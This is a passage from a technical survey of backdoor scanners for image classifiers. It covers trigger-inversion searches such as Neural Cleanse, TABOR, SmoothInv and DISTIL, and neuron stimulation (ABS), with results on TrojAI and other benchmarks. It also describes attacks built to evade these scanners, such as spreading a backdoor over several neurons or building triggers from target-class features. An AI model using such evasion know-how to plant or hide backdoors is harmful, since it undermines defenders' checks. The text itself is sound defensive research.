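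The threshold on $p$ is meant to equal the false-alarm rate, but at a threshold of 0.2, the five versions of the test flagged between 0 and 8% of clean networks instead of 20%. The rate was lower because the clean reciprocals had fewer large values than a Gamma distribution predicts. On other networks, the test could raise more false alarms than the threshold implies.

Later versions use the sizes differently in the test. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a separate test for each possible target label, with $G$ fitted to the pairs that don't involve that target. The overall p-value is $1-(1-p_{\min})^K$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest p-value from these tests. *L-RED* (2020) uses one size per label, leaves out only the largest reciprocal when fitting $G$, and computes $p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^K$.

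For the invented sizes above with one target label, the L-RED formula gives a $p$ of practically zero, because the reciprocal of 14 is more than five times as large as any other. With four target labels, the reciprocals for three of them remain among the nine values used to fit $G$, and $p$ rises to about 0.4. The test corrects for the number of labels but still depends on there being a single target.

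### Does a change for one image work on others?

In a 2022 paper, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis proposed expected transferability, a statistic designed for networks with two labels or several backdoors. It measures how well a change found for one image works on others, and does not use the trigger's size.

Take a clean image $x$ from class $i$ of a two-label network and search for the smallest change that flips it to the other label. Different starting points give slightly different changes, so the search runs repeatedly. Let $T(x)$ be the set of other images in the class that at least one of these changes also flips. For two random images $X$ and $Y$ of the class, the statistic is

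$$\text{ET}_i = P\big(Y \in T(X)\big).$$

In a clean network, a change that moves one image to the other label relies on details of that image and usually fails on the next. If the other label is the target of a backdoor, the search for such a change tends to find the trigger, which works on nearly all images. Xiang and colleagues call the other label a target if the expected transferability, $\text{ET}_i$, is above 1/2.

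The threshold comes from a short piece of algebra. Let $P_{\text{MT}}$ be the probability that each image's change also flips the other image, and $P_{\text{NT}}$ the probability that neither does. Changes are equally likely to transfer from $X$ to $Y$ as from $Y$ to $X$. Adding the two probabilities counts pairs that transfer in one direction once and pairs that transfer in both directions twice, so

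$$2\,\text{ET}_i = (1 - P_{\text{NT}}) + P_{\text{MT}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{ET}_i = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{MT}} - P_{\text{NT}}).$$

For any network, the statistic exceeds 1/2 exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. The claim that changes usually fail to transfer in clean networks is empirical. The researchers checked it on 50 pairs of images from each of six clean networks. For most pairs, a change that flipped the classification of both images had to be larger than the change needed for either one alone.

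Xiang and colleagues then tested networks with two labels drawn from six datasets, using 20 clean images per class and the same threshold throughout. For triggers added faintly to the image, the method detected 136 of 145 backdoored networks and raised no false alarms on 145 clean ones. For patch triggers, it used the Neural Cleanse search and detected 103 of 105 backdoored networks, but wrongly flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger would run both searches and get any false alarms from either. Xiang and colleagues attribute many of the missed backdoors to searches that returned something unrelated to the trigger. They suspect the false alarms come from ordinary class features small enough to fit in a patch.

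When there are more than two labels, the method treats all classes except the suspected target as one large class. In a further experiment, the researchers compared three scores on five-label networks trained on CIFAR-10 data, using the same search algorithm and three clean images per class. The table gives the number of correct verdicts out of ten.

| Score | One target label | Two target labels | No backdoor |
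|---|---|---|---|
| Expected transferability | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Order-statistic p-value | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Anomaly index | 6 | 2 | 7 |

The p-value failed on all ten networks with two targets, as expected from its assumption of a single target, though the groups are small. Transferability would probably miss a source-specific backdoor in a network with many labels, because the trigger would transfer among images of the source class but not among the pooled classes. The method can also be slow, since the upper bound on its running time grows with the cube of the number of labels, although the actual searches usually stopped much earlier.

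### Suppressing a label's ordinary features

Class subspace orthogonalization, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the search so that clean labels are less likely to produce small triggers. The search has to avoid the ordinary features of a class, such as an airplane's wing. This should make clean labels much harder to reach, while the planted trigger still leads to the target label.

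The argument is exact for a linear classifier. The score of label $k$ for an input $y$ is $w_k^\top y$, and with some training methods the weights $w_k$ of a clean label are a weighted sum of that class's training images. Any input orthogonal to all those images therefore scores zero for that label. The target label's weights also include triggered images from other classes, so some inputs orthogonal to the target class's own clean images still score above zero.

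A deep network needs an approximation. For each label $t$, the method learns a mask $v_t$ over the activations of the last convolutional layer. The mask keeps activations that are enough to recognize the class and whose removal makes it unrecognizable. Writing $S(x)$ for the activations that an image produces, $D_t$ for the clean images of class $t$ and $x'$ for an image stamped with the current trigger, the penalty is

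$$C_t(x') = \frac{1}{|D_t|} \sum_{x \in D_t} \max\big(0,\; \cos(S(x'),\, v_t \odot S(x))\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the arrays element by element. The penalty is high when the stamped image resembles real members of class $t$ inside the network. Yang and colleagues add it to the Neural Cleanse loss with a weight of 0.01 and score the resulting mask sizes as before. They used ten clean images per class. The table shows the results for universal backdoors without and with the penalty, counting a detection only if the scanner also named the right target label.

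| Dataset | Clean runs passed | Patches detected | Faint patches detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% → 70% | 90% → 100% | 82% → 100% |
| GTSRB | 62% → 74% | 72% → 82% | 54% → 90% |
| TinyImageNet | 10% → 28% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

The penalty improved detection but did less to reduce false alarms. Neural Cleanse still flagged 72% of the clean runs on TinyImageNet, too many for practical use. The best results came from adding the penalty to maximum-margin detection, a method that looks for inputs on which one label leads all the others by a wide margin. That combination flagged between 4% and 14% of clean runs on the three datasets.

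An attacker who knows about the penalty could build the trigger from the target class's own features. Yang and colleagues tried this by blending random pieces of a dog's face into training images, with "dog" as the target label. At the strongest blend, the network's internal representations of triggered images were almost as similar to those of real dogs (0.64 on average) as those of real dogs were to each other (0.67). The maximum-margin version still detected the backdoor in 90% of runs, although the dog's face was plainly visible in the images at that strength.

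## How was the pixel search improved after Neural Cleanse?

A scanner with a sound verdict rule still fails if its search returns a poor trigger. The Neural Cleanse search sometimes produces a mask that is scattered across the image or far too large, and sometimes stops at a local optimum such as the airplane's wing. Its two variables, the mask and the pattern, also interfere with each other. Later methods still look for a small change that makes the classifier assign every image the same label, but they search for it differently.

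### Penalties for implausible triggers

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) began by examining the false triggers that the Neural Cleanse search produced on a clean and a backdoored traffic-sign network. Some were scattered specks or covered much of the image. Others were compact but hid the sign itself. The search also returned triggers that covered the planted one and much of the area around it.

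TABOR adds four penalties to the loss. In the table, $m$ is the mask, $\Delta$ is the pattern, $\Delta' = (1-m)\odot\Delta$ is the part of the pattern outside the mask, $y$ is the image's true label and $y_t$ is the label being tested. $E$ is the sum of the L1 and L2 norms, and $s$ is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring values.

| Penalty | What it discourages |
|---|---|
| $\lambda_1 E(m) + \lambda_2 E(\Delta')$ | large masks, and colour outside the mask |
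| $\lambda_3 s(m) + \lambda_4 s(\Delta')$ | scattered triggers |
| $\lambda_5\, \ell(y, f(x\odot(1-m)))$ | triggers that hide the object |
| $\lambda_6\, \ell(y_t, f(m\odot\Delta))$ | triggers padded with irrelevant pixels |

The second penalty works because a scattered trigger has more edges. Sixteen isolated pixels at full strength each differ from four neighbours, for a total of 64 differences, while a solid 4×4 block has 16. The third penalty blacks out the area under the mask and requires the network to still recognize the object. The fourth requires the trigger to produce the target label by itself on a black background, but it doesn't directly penalize harmless extra pixels, so the size penalty still has to remove them.

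TABOR also replaces trigger size in the outlier test with a score that combines size, scatter, success rate and the network's accuracy on versions of the last two checks. Guo and colleagues tested it on 20 backdoored GTSRB networks with squares or Firefox logos in the corners. In 18 of them, TABOR's trigger overlapped the planted one better than Neural Cleanse's did. On ImageNet, TABOR often found only a fragment of the planted trigger. For one 100×100 logo, 92.5% of the recovered mask lay on the logo, but the mask covered only 10.5% of the logo.

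TABOR's third penalty assumes that triggers sit away from the object, and Guo and colleagues considered only triggers in corners. In the TrojAI competition, the polygon triggers were on the signs. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared scanners on the competition's first four rounds. TABOR did better than Neural Cleanse in the first two rounds, with ROC-AUCs of 0.71 and 0.66 against 0.50 and 0.63, but worse in the next two, with 0.50 and 0.52 against 0.61 and 0.58.

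### One connected region

A smoothness term also penalizes the border of a solid sticker. Hu and colleagues wanted a penalty that allowed a trigger of any shape or size as long as it was in one piece. They based it on persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that tracks how the pieces of a shape appear and merge.

Think of the mask as a landscape whose height at each pixel is the mask value, flooded almost to the top. As the water falls, each peak emerges as an island, and islands later join when the water drops below the pass between them. A peak's birth is the water level at which it emerges, and its death is the level at which it joins a higher island. The penalty is

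$$L_{\text{topo}} = \sum_{p \neq p^*} \big(\text{birth}(p) - \text{death}(p)\big)^2,$$

where $p^*$ is the most prominent peak, which the penalty ignores. Suppose a mask has peaks of 0.9 and 0.6 with a pass of 0.2 between them. The lower peak adds $(0.6-0.2)^2 = 0.16$. Gradient descent reduces this by lowering that peak and raising the pass, so the second piece either disappears or merges with the first.

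The other change concerns the target label. Neural Cleanse searches once per label, whereas Hu and colleagues only push the image away from its original label and accept whichever label comes next. This saves time but can easily lead to the wrong label. They therefore run the search three times per image and add a penalty for resembling the earlier results,

$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{j<i} \lVert m\odot\Delta - m_j\odot\Delta_j \rVert_2,$$

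where $m_j$ and $\Delta_j$ are the mask and pattern from run $j$. The more a new trigger differs from the old ones, the lower the loss.

The resulting scanner had an ROC-AUC of 0.87 to 0.92 on the four TrojAI rounds. Much of its lead over Neural Cleanse probably comes from how it decides whether a network is backdoored. Hu and colleagues trained a second neural network, on hundreds of networks known to be clean or backdoored, to judge the recovered triggers by their shape, colour and effect. On the fourth round, removing the topological penalty lowered the score only from 0.92 to 0.89, and removing the diversity penalty lowered it only to 0.85. With just 25 labelled networks for training, the complete method scored 0.77. The topological penalty also sped up the search, which found a reasonable trigger after about 30 iterations instead of 50.

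### A search without a mask

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, blame many bad triggers on the multiplication of mask and pattern. For a single value $x'$ in the stamped image, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial x'}{\partial m} = \Delta - x, \qquad \frac{\partial x'}{\partial \Delta} = m.$$

When a pixel's mask value is near zero, its pattern colour has almost no effect on the loss, so the search barely corrects the colour. If the colour is wrong, raising the mask value increases the loss. The search can therefore leave out a pixel that belongs in the trigger.

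The search also tends to leave many faint pixels. Tao and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to find a trigger that makes a clean CIFAR-10 network classify airplanes as dogs. It changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them only slightly, and worked on 66% of images. They then set the smallest mask values to zero, a few at a time, and the success rate fell quickly once about 150 pixels were left. The L1 penalty doesn't prevent the search from leaving so many faint pixels, since it doesn't favour a few strong pixels over many faint ones.

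Their method drops the mask and gives every colour value two variables, $b^+$ for brightening and $b^-$ for darkening. With $g(b) = \tfrac12(\tanh b + 1)$, which runs from 0 to 1, the altered image is

$$x' = \text{clip}\big(x + 255\,g(b^+) - 255\,g(b^-)\big),$$

where clip keeps the result between 0 and 255. The loss is

$$\ell(y_t, f(x')) + \alpha \sum_{i,j}\Big[\max_c g\big(b^+_{i,j,c}/10\big) + \max_c g\big(b^-_{i,j,c}/10\big)\Big].$$

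The sum runs over pixels and uses the maximum over the three colour channels, so changing all three is penalised no more than changing one. The search adjusts $\alpha$ according to the success rate, much as Neural Cleanse adjusts $\lambda$.

The function $g$ is flat at both ends, so a pixel tends to settle at no change or at the largest possible change. Using separate variables for darkening and brightening makes the curve flat at zero change in both directions. A single variable running from full darkening to full brightening would be simpler, but its curve would be steepest at zero change, so few pixels would stay unchanged.

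Tao and colleagues compared the searches on a clean ImageNet network, using eight pairs of source and target classes and 50 images per search:

| | Neural Cleanse | Mask-free search |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed, of 50,176 | 25,688 to 29,165 | 432 to 822 |
| Average success on new images | 42% | 62% |
| Minutes per trigger | about 9 | about 4 |

The pixel counts exaggerate the difference because a barely altered pixel counts as much as a fully replaced one, while Neural Cleanse minimizes the sum of the mask values rather than the number of pixels. A fairer test on CIFAR-10 covered all pairs of classes and trimmed the Neural Cleanse triggers to the same number of pixels as the mask-free ones. Trimming lowered the average success rate of the Neural Cleanse triggers from 66% to 40%, compared with 78% for the mask-free triggers.

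The benefit for detection was much smaller. Putting the new search into K-Arm raised its accuracy by 2%, from close to 90%, on 300 networks from rounds 2 to 4 of TrojAI. A scanner relies on the difference in size between planted and natural triggers, and a better search can find smaller versions of both. The new search helped more on four networks whose trigger was a slight warp of the whole image. Their anomaly index was between 1.03 and 1.74 with Neural Cleanse, below the detection threshold of 2, and between 2.25 and 3.15 with the new search. Tao and colleagues found that these networks had learned low-level features such as curly lines, which a small trigger can imitate.

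### Many triggers for one backdoor

Even a search that avoids these faults returns only one trigger, though a network may respond to several. When Guo and colleagues planted two triggers for the same label, both TABOR and Neural Cleanse recovered only one.

A network backdoored with a single trigger also responds to a family of other triggers. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a 3×3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and repeated the search from random starting points. The triggers they found formed a continuous set, and many worked better than the original. One network trained on a checkerboard also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to patterns in between.

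Qiao and colleagues therefore train a generator, a small network $G$ that turns random noise $z$ into triggers, instead of optimizing one trigger. Its loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \beta - F(G(z))\big) - \alpha\,\hat{I},$$

where $F$ is the probability that the classifier gives the target label to an image with that trigger. The first term is zero once this probability reaches $\beta$. $\hat{I}$ is an estimate of the entropy of the triggers, a measure of how varied they are, and it stops the generator from producing the same trigger every time. Separate generators with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 cover wider and narrower parts of the family.

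The tests used 51 black-and-white triggers, which represent all 512 possible 3×3 patterns once rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same. The generated triggers worked on average at least 94.3% of the time for the true target label and at most 5.8% for any other. They also made repair more reliable. After the network was retrained to ignore them, the original trigger worked at most 5.9% of the time with the best setting, compared with up to 51% after retraining on a single recovered trigger. But the defender has to know the approximate size of the trigger. Here the generator produced 3×3 patches to match the attacker's, which probably explains much of the wide gap in success rates between the true target label and the others.

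Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, use one generator for all labels. It receives random noise $z$ and a label $t$, and outputs a trigger $G(z,t)$ to add to the image. Its training loss has three parts: a term for producing label $t$, a term that keeps the altered image similar to an ordinary one, and a size penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert G(z,t)\rVert_1 - \text{threshold}\big).$$

DeepInspect needs no clean images. For each class, it makes substitutes by adjusting an input until the classifier is confident that the input belongs to that class. After training its trigger generator, DeepInspect looks for a label with an unusually small trigger, using a version of the MAD test that measures spread only among sizes below the median.

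Sharing one generator saves time when there are many labels. Chen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times as fast as DeepInspect on MNIST's 10 labels and 1.2 times as fast on GTSRB's 43, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times as fast as Neural Cleanse with 1,000 labels and 9.7 times as fast with 2,622. DeepInspect also detected GTSRB backdoors with 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 square triggers that Neural Cleanse missed, but in that comparison Neural Cleanse had to use the reconstructed images too. When both methods had real clean images, they performed about equally well, so DeepInspect's detection advantage is mainly for defenders who have no data. Chen and colleagues describe DeepInspect as needing only the classifier's output probabilities, but training a generator through a classifier normally requires the classifier's gradients as well.

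### Why the gradient leads to a trigger

The existence of a family of triggers helps explain why gradient search works. If 8 correct pixels out of 16 raise the target label's probability, and 9 raise it further, the search can assemble the trigger gradually. If the network responded only to one exact arrangement of all 16, an image with 15 correct pixels would produce the same output as an image with none, so the gradient would give the search no direction.

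The search's success depends on the change rate, which is how much the network's output changes for a given small change to a triggered image. When the rate is low, imperfect copies of the trigger still work, so the search can start far from the trigger and move toward it. Ordinary poisoning seems to produce backdoors with a low change rate, judging by the continuous sets that Qiao and colleagues found. Training that makes the output change more sharply around the trigger makes the search less effective.

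### A trigger from one image

Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, make the network's response smoother before they search. Their method, SmoothInv, replaces the classifier $f$ with its average output over $N$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\bar{f}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x+\delta_k), \qquad \delta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

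The search uses 40 noisy copies. The noise tends to destroy ordinary adversarial changes, which often depend on exact pixel values, but a trigger that works in many imperfect versions survives. With noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a planted nine-pixel trigger still worked on 94.9% of images.

SmoothInv starts from a single clean image $x$ and looks for a change $p$ that minimizes $-\log \bar{f}(x+p)_{y_t}$, subject to $\lVert p\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$. It uses no mask or size penalty, only the fixed limit $\epsilon$, so the size of the change can't identify the target label. Instead, SmoothInv adds the same change to other images and checks whether they are also classified as $y_t$, a test similar to expected transferability.

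Sun and Kolter ran several methods on one image at a time and measured how often the recovered trigger worked on other images. The table shows averages over ten starting images on four backdoored networks. "Plain search" is SmoothInv without the noise.

| Method | Polygon | 30×30 square | Nine pixels | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 100% | 54% | 99% | 80% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
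| Topological prior | 28% | 22% | 0% | 4% |
| Mask-free search | 11% | 24% | 31% | 43% |
| Plain search | 36% | 54% | 84% | 85% |
| SmoothInv | 88% | 88% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The smoothing made a large difference for the polygon and the square. The plain search already did well on the two tiny triggers, so dropping the mask and the size penalty must account for much of the improvement over the older methods. The allowed change was also large, with $\epsilon$ set to 5 or 10, while the single-pixel trigger has an average L2 size of about 1. But SmoothInv put its changes in the right place, the top left corner, for both tiny triggers.

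SmoothInv identified the correct target label in all four networks, but Sun and Kolter left its use as a scanner to future work. They also tried to defeat it by training a network to label triggered images correctly whenever noise was present. The planted trigger's success rate fell from 99% to 93%, and SmoothInv still recovered triggers that worked 89% of the time. Sun and Kolter say the method doesn't work for filters and warps, probably because a limit on L2 size suits only patches.

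### Searching with a diffusion model

DISTIL, a method that Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DISTIL*, no longer adjusts pixels freely. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into a realistic image over many small steps. At each step, DISTIL also pushes the image $x$ in the direction

$$\nabla_x \log \frac{f(y_t \mid x)}{f(y_s \mid x)},$$

which makes the target label $y_t$ more likely and the source label $y_s$ less likely. It adds random noise at every step to disrupt fragile adversarial patterns. The diffusion model keeps the result close to the kinds of images it learned from, which leaves less room for adversarial noise. DISTIL accepts the final image as a candidate trigger if the classifier gives it the target label with high probability, such as 95%.

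DISTIL's final step tests the candidate trigger by adding it to images of the source class and measuring how far the probabilities shift from the source label to the target. The search needs no data, but this test needs some clean images, even though Mirzaei and colleagues call the method data-free.

Much of DISTIL's accuracy comes from its diffusion model. Across six TrojAI rounds, the full method classified 82% to 86% of networks correctly, compared with 57% to 75% when the same search ran directly on pixels. Both versions had access to clean images. The next table compares older scanners with DISTIL when its search uses no clean images.

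| Accuracy by TrojAI round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 75% | 72% | 63% | 61% | 59% | 53% |
| Mask-free search | 77% | 71% | 59% | 52% | 56% | 53% |
| Topological prior | 75% | 65% | 63% | 62% | 55% | 54% |
| SmoothInv | 78% | 75% | 68% | 66% | 62% | 59% |
| K-Arm | 91% | 90% | 76% | 82% | 79% | 62% |
| DISTIL | 83% | 83% | 80% | 78% | 85% | 80% |

K-Arm, from 2021, was still the most accurate of these methods in rounds 0, 1 and 3. The mask-free search and the topological prior did no better overall than Neural Cleanse, although their inventors had measured improvements. Mirzaei and colleagues had an interest in their own method's success, but that doesn't explain why these two methods failed to beat the older Neural Cleanse. Finding smaller or tidier triggers evidently doesn't guarantee more accurate backdoor detection.

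All the older methods in the table are still used as baselines, as is artificial brain stimulation. This comparison does not include TABOR, DeepInspect or the generators of Qiao and colleagues. New work, such as class subspace orthogonalization, still builds on Neural Cleanse.

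## How does artificial brain stimulation find compromised neurons?

The searches described so far adjust an image and observe the network's output. Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) instead changes the activation of one neuron in the network at a time and records the effect on the logits. Liu and colleagues named it after electrical brain stimulation, a nineteenth-century technique in which a researcher applies a current to part of a brain and watches the response. If a neuron in the network can push the output to one label by itself, whatever the image, ABS tries to build a trigger that activates it.

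Compromised neurons are the neurons in a poisoned network that detect the trigger. Liu and colleagues expect them to exist because the network has to learn to detect the trigger, and most likely does so with one neuron or a small group.

### Varying one activation

ABS first runs the network on a clean image $x$. It then picks a neuron $\alpha$ in some inner layer, sets its activation to a value $v$, keeps every other neuron in that layer at the activation it had for $x$, and computes the remaining layers. The logit of label $i$ is then a function of $v$ alone, called the neuron stimulation function $Z_{i,x}(v)$. There is one such function for every combination of neuron, label and image.

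Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network that has two labels, "airplane" and "car", and a layer with two neurons, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. On a clean image, the activations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 20 and 0, and the logit for "car" is 0.1. As ABS varies $\alpha$, the logit for "car" peaks sharply at 1.2 when $\alpha$ is near 70, and the network's output changes to "car". Varying $\beta$ produces no such peak.

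Before the attack, the network gave "car" a high logit only for particular combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which formed a single hill when the logit was plotted against the two activations. The backdoor replaces the hill with a ridge at $\alpha \approx 70$ that extends across all values of $\beta$. ABS can therefore start from any image and cross the ridge by varying $\alpha$, which is why it can work with one image per label.

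### Why ABS samples the curves

Most of the networks in these experiments use the ReLU function, $\max(0,u)$, as the non-linear step in each layer. For a neuron $\gamma$ in the layer after $\alpha$, this gives

$$f_\gamma(v) = \max\big(0,\; w_{\alpha\gamma}\,v + c_\gamma\big),$$

where $w_{\alpha\gamma}$ is the weight from $\alpha$ to $\gamma$. The constant $c_\gamma$ collects the bias and the contributions of the other neurons, which ABS holds fixed. The graph of $f_\gamma$ is two straight lines that meet at $v = -c_\gamma/w_{\alpha\gamma}$.

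Further layers add these functions together and apply ReLU again. Suppose two neurons have the outputs $\max(0, v-60)$ and $\max(0, v-70)$, and a neuron in the next layer adds the first output and subtracts twice the second. The later neuron's input is zero up to $v=60$, rises to 10 at $v=70$ and returns to zero at $v=80$. Beyond 80 the input is negative, so ReLU sets the output to zero, which creates a third bend. The output is a narrow peak made of straight segments. Every neuron stimulation function in such a network is also piecewise linear and has no jumps.

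An exact algorithm could compute all the bends layer by layer. With $N$ neurons per layer, the first layer after $\alpha$ can create $N$ bends, and each neuron in the next layer can add another bend within every segment. In the worst case, $k$ layers therefore create on the order of $N^k$ bends, or a million for three layers of 100 neurons. Real networks have far fewer, but Liu and colleagues' exact implementation still took hours on a ResNet.

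ABS samples the functions instead. It starts from the neuron's observed activation and moves up and down, running only the layers above the neuron for each sample. If three successive points on a label's curve don't lie roughly on a straight line, ABS adds samples between them. On the way up, once all the curves have kept a constant slope for several samples, it spaces the next samples exponentially further apart to confirm that the slopes stay constant, and then stops. On the way down, it stops at zero, the lowest output a ReLU neuron can have.

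ABS can miss a narrow peak that falls between samples if the three nearest points happen to lie on a line. To reduce this risk, it offsets the sampling points for different labels. The labels' curves depend on the same inner neurons, so they usually bend at the same activations. A peak that the samples for "airplane" miss may therefore show up as a bend in the samples for "car", and ABS then samples that region more closely. It can still miss a peak if no label's samples show a bend.

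### Choosing the candidates

Many ordinary neurons also raise some label's logit. To rank them, ABS computes an elevation for each neuron and label:

$$E_i(\alpha) = \min_{x}\Big[\max_v Z_{i,x}(v) - z_i(x)\Big].$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the label's ordinary logit, and the minimum is over the clean images outside class $i$. The neuron's score is its largest elevation minus its second-largest. The invented numbers below show why ABS uses a minimum and a difference.

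| Neuron | Rise in "airplane" on three images | Smallest rise | Elevation of next-best label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 10 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 12, 11, 12 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 14, 1, 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only neuron A behaves as a compromised neuron should, even though it raises "airplane" the least on average. Neuron B raises another label almost as much as "airplane", so it probably represents a feature that the two classes share. Liu and colleagues found a real example in a CIFAR-10 network, an ordinary neuron that raised two labels by similar amounts. Neuron C has a large effect on some images and almost none on others, whereas a trigger should work on all of them.

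### Building a trigger for a candidate

A high score shows what would happen if a neuron reached a certain activation, but perhaps no image can make it do so. ABS therefore takes the ten highest-scoring neurons and searches for a trigger for each one. With mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ as in Neural Cleanse, and $x'$ for the stamped image, it minimizes

$$w_1 D(x,x') - w_2\, h_\alpha(x') + w_3 |m| - w_4\, \text{SSIM}(x,x').$$

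$h_\alpha(x')$ is the candidate's activation, and $D$ is the change in the activations of all other neurons in its layer. SSIM measures how similar two images look and matters mainly for colour filters. If the mask exceeds a maximum size, usually 6% of the image, the loss includes a large extra penalty.

This loss is designed to reproduce the conditions of the stimulation experiment, with one neuron's activation high and the others unchanged. Unlike the Neural Cleanse loss, it has no term for the target label, so ABS checks afterwards whether the model assigns that label to the stamped images. The code that Liu published for the TrojAI competition adds a term that raises the target label's logit directly.

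An ordinary neuron usually fails this test because it shares its input with others. A pattern that excites a wing detector will also excite detectors for straight edges and pale backgrounds, so the search can't raise one neuron's activation without changing the others. Liu and colleagues call this confounding. A compromised neuron's activation should be easier to raise on its own, since the attacker trained the neuron to respond to the trigger on any background.

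In one example from a backdoored MNIST network, an ordinary neuron and a compromised one had similar stimulation functions. The ordinary neuron's activation never rose above 1.8 on any of the images, including triggered ones, and this was too low to affect the label. The compromised neuron's activation reached 10.4.

The recovered triggers show the same difference between compromised neurons and rejected candidates. In CIFAR-10 networks with the Network-in-Network architecture, they increased the activations of compromised neurons by an average of 102 times the original value, and those of rejected candidates by 7.6 times. The largest logit rose from 10 to 113 for compromised neurons, but only from 9 to 18 for rejected ones. The gap was much smaller in an age classifier, where activations rose by 20 times for compromised neurons and 8 times for rejected ones.

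### Colour filters

A colour filter changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the image, so no fixed pattern can reproduce it. For these triggers, ABS replaces the mask and pattern with a simple transformation. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of the original pixel and the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels in a small window around it. The search adjusts the weights to minimise the same loss. The SSIM term keeps the transformation from changing the image beyond recognition.

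This one layer was enough to imitate the two Instagram filters that Liu and colleagues used as triggers: Nashville, which makes pictures yellowish, and Gotham, which makes them almost black and white. They left more complex transformations to future work. The search is sensitive to the SSIM weight. In tests on one architecture, the recovered triggers worked 98% of the time at the default weight of 10 but only 25% at 100. Varying $w_2$ and $w_3$ by a factor of 10,000 made no difference.

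### Results on 321 networks

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, covering seven architectures and six datasets. They trained 170 of the backdoored networks, using five patches, two faint perturbations and the two filters as triggers. The other seven came from earlier papers. ABS received one image per label, built triggers from 30% of the images and tested them on the rest. A network's score is the success rate of its best recovered trigger.

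| Dataset | Scores of backdoored networks | Highest score of a clean network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90–100% | 80% |
| GTSRB | 93–100% | 65% |
| ImageNet | 90–100% | 20% |
| VGG-Face | 100% | 10% |
| Faces in eight age groups | 100% | 38% |
| US traffic signs | 77–98% | 5% |

The scores of backdoored and clean networks don't overlap within any dataset, although the last four datasets had only one clean network each. No single threshold works for all six datasets, because one backdoored traffic-sign network scored 77% and two clean CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture scored 80%, with triggers that resembled deer antlers. Liu and colleagues propose comparing each network's score with those of 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same network and flagging outliers. They report the raw scores but not which networks this comparison flags, so the experiment doesn't give a false-alarm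 rate for the complete scanner.

The same choice affects the comparison with Neural Cleanse. The table compares the average success rates of triggers recovered by ABS, which are 95% to 100% for patches and perturbations, with the much lower detection rates of Neural Cleanse, which count the networks in which it named the right target label. ABS still seems to have been better on these networks, given how well its scores separate the two groups. The difference was largest for filters, where Neural Cleanse detected at most 33% of the backdoors even with the full training set. ABS also worked on patches covering up to 25% of the image, as long as the maximum mask size was at least that large.

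ABS's running time depends mostly on the number of neurons, whereas Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every label. The table gives times in seconds, with one image per label for both methods.

| Network | Labels | Stimulation | Building triggers | ABS in total | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 10 | 120 | 180 | 300 | 820 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 10 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 1,370 |
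| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 43 | 480 | 1,100 | 1,580 | 50,400 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 1,000 | 4,320 | 600 | 4,920 | unfinished |
| VGG-Face, VGG | 2,622 | 18,000 | 300 | 18,300 | unfinished after 96 hours |

ABS can lose its speed advantage over Neural Cleanse when there are few labels. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured running times of about 1,900 seconds for ABS and 1,800 for Neural Cleanse in *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences.

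### One neuron, one trigger, any image

ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. Liu and colleagues tried to violate this assumption with three attacks that each add a penalty during training. One penalty makes activations within a layer more alike, and the other two keep activations similar for clean and triggered images. All three should spread the backdoor across several neurons. The researchers generally strengthened each penalty until accuracy on clean images had dropped by about 3%. ABS still detected every backdoored network, but it had to build triggers for 40 candidates instead of 10.

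They also found that their ordinary backdoored networks had between two and eight compromised neurons on average, and that any one of these was enough to recover a working trigger. In a test on 15 networks, exciting all of them together did not produce better triggers. Detecting an attack in which no single neuron has much effect would require stimulating groups of neurons, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly.

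ABS also assumes that each target label has only one trigger and that the trigger works on images of any class. To test ABS when the trigger works on only one class, Liu and colleagues planted ten source-specific backdoors in a CIFAR-10 ResNet, each causing images of one class to be classified as the next. With five extra images per label, ABS found nine of the ten. But in a clean network, it also found a trigger that made every test image of one class be classified as "deer". Such false alarms are more likely when a trigger only has to work on a single class. The ranking rule can also discard the right neuron. If a neuron detects the trigger but later layers respond to it only on images of the source class, stimulating it has little effect on images of other classes, so its minimum effect over images is close to zero.

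Each target label still had only one trigger in that test. Liu and colleagues didn't test backdoors that need a combination of triggers, which they consider outside the method's scope.

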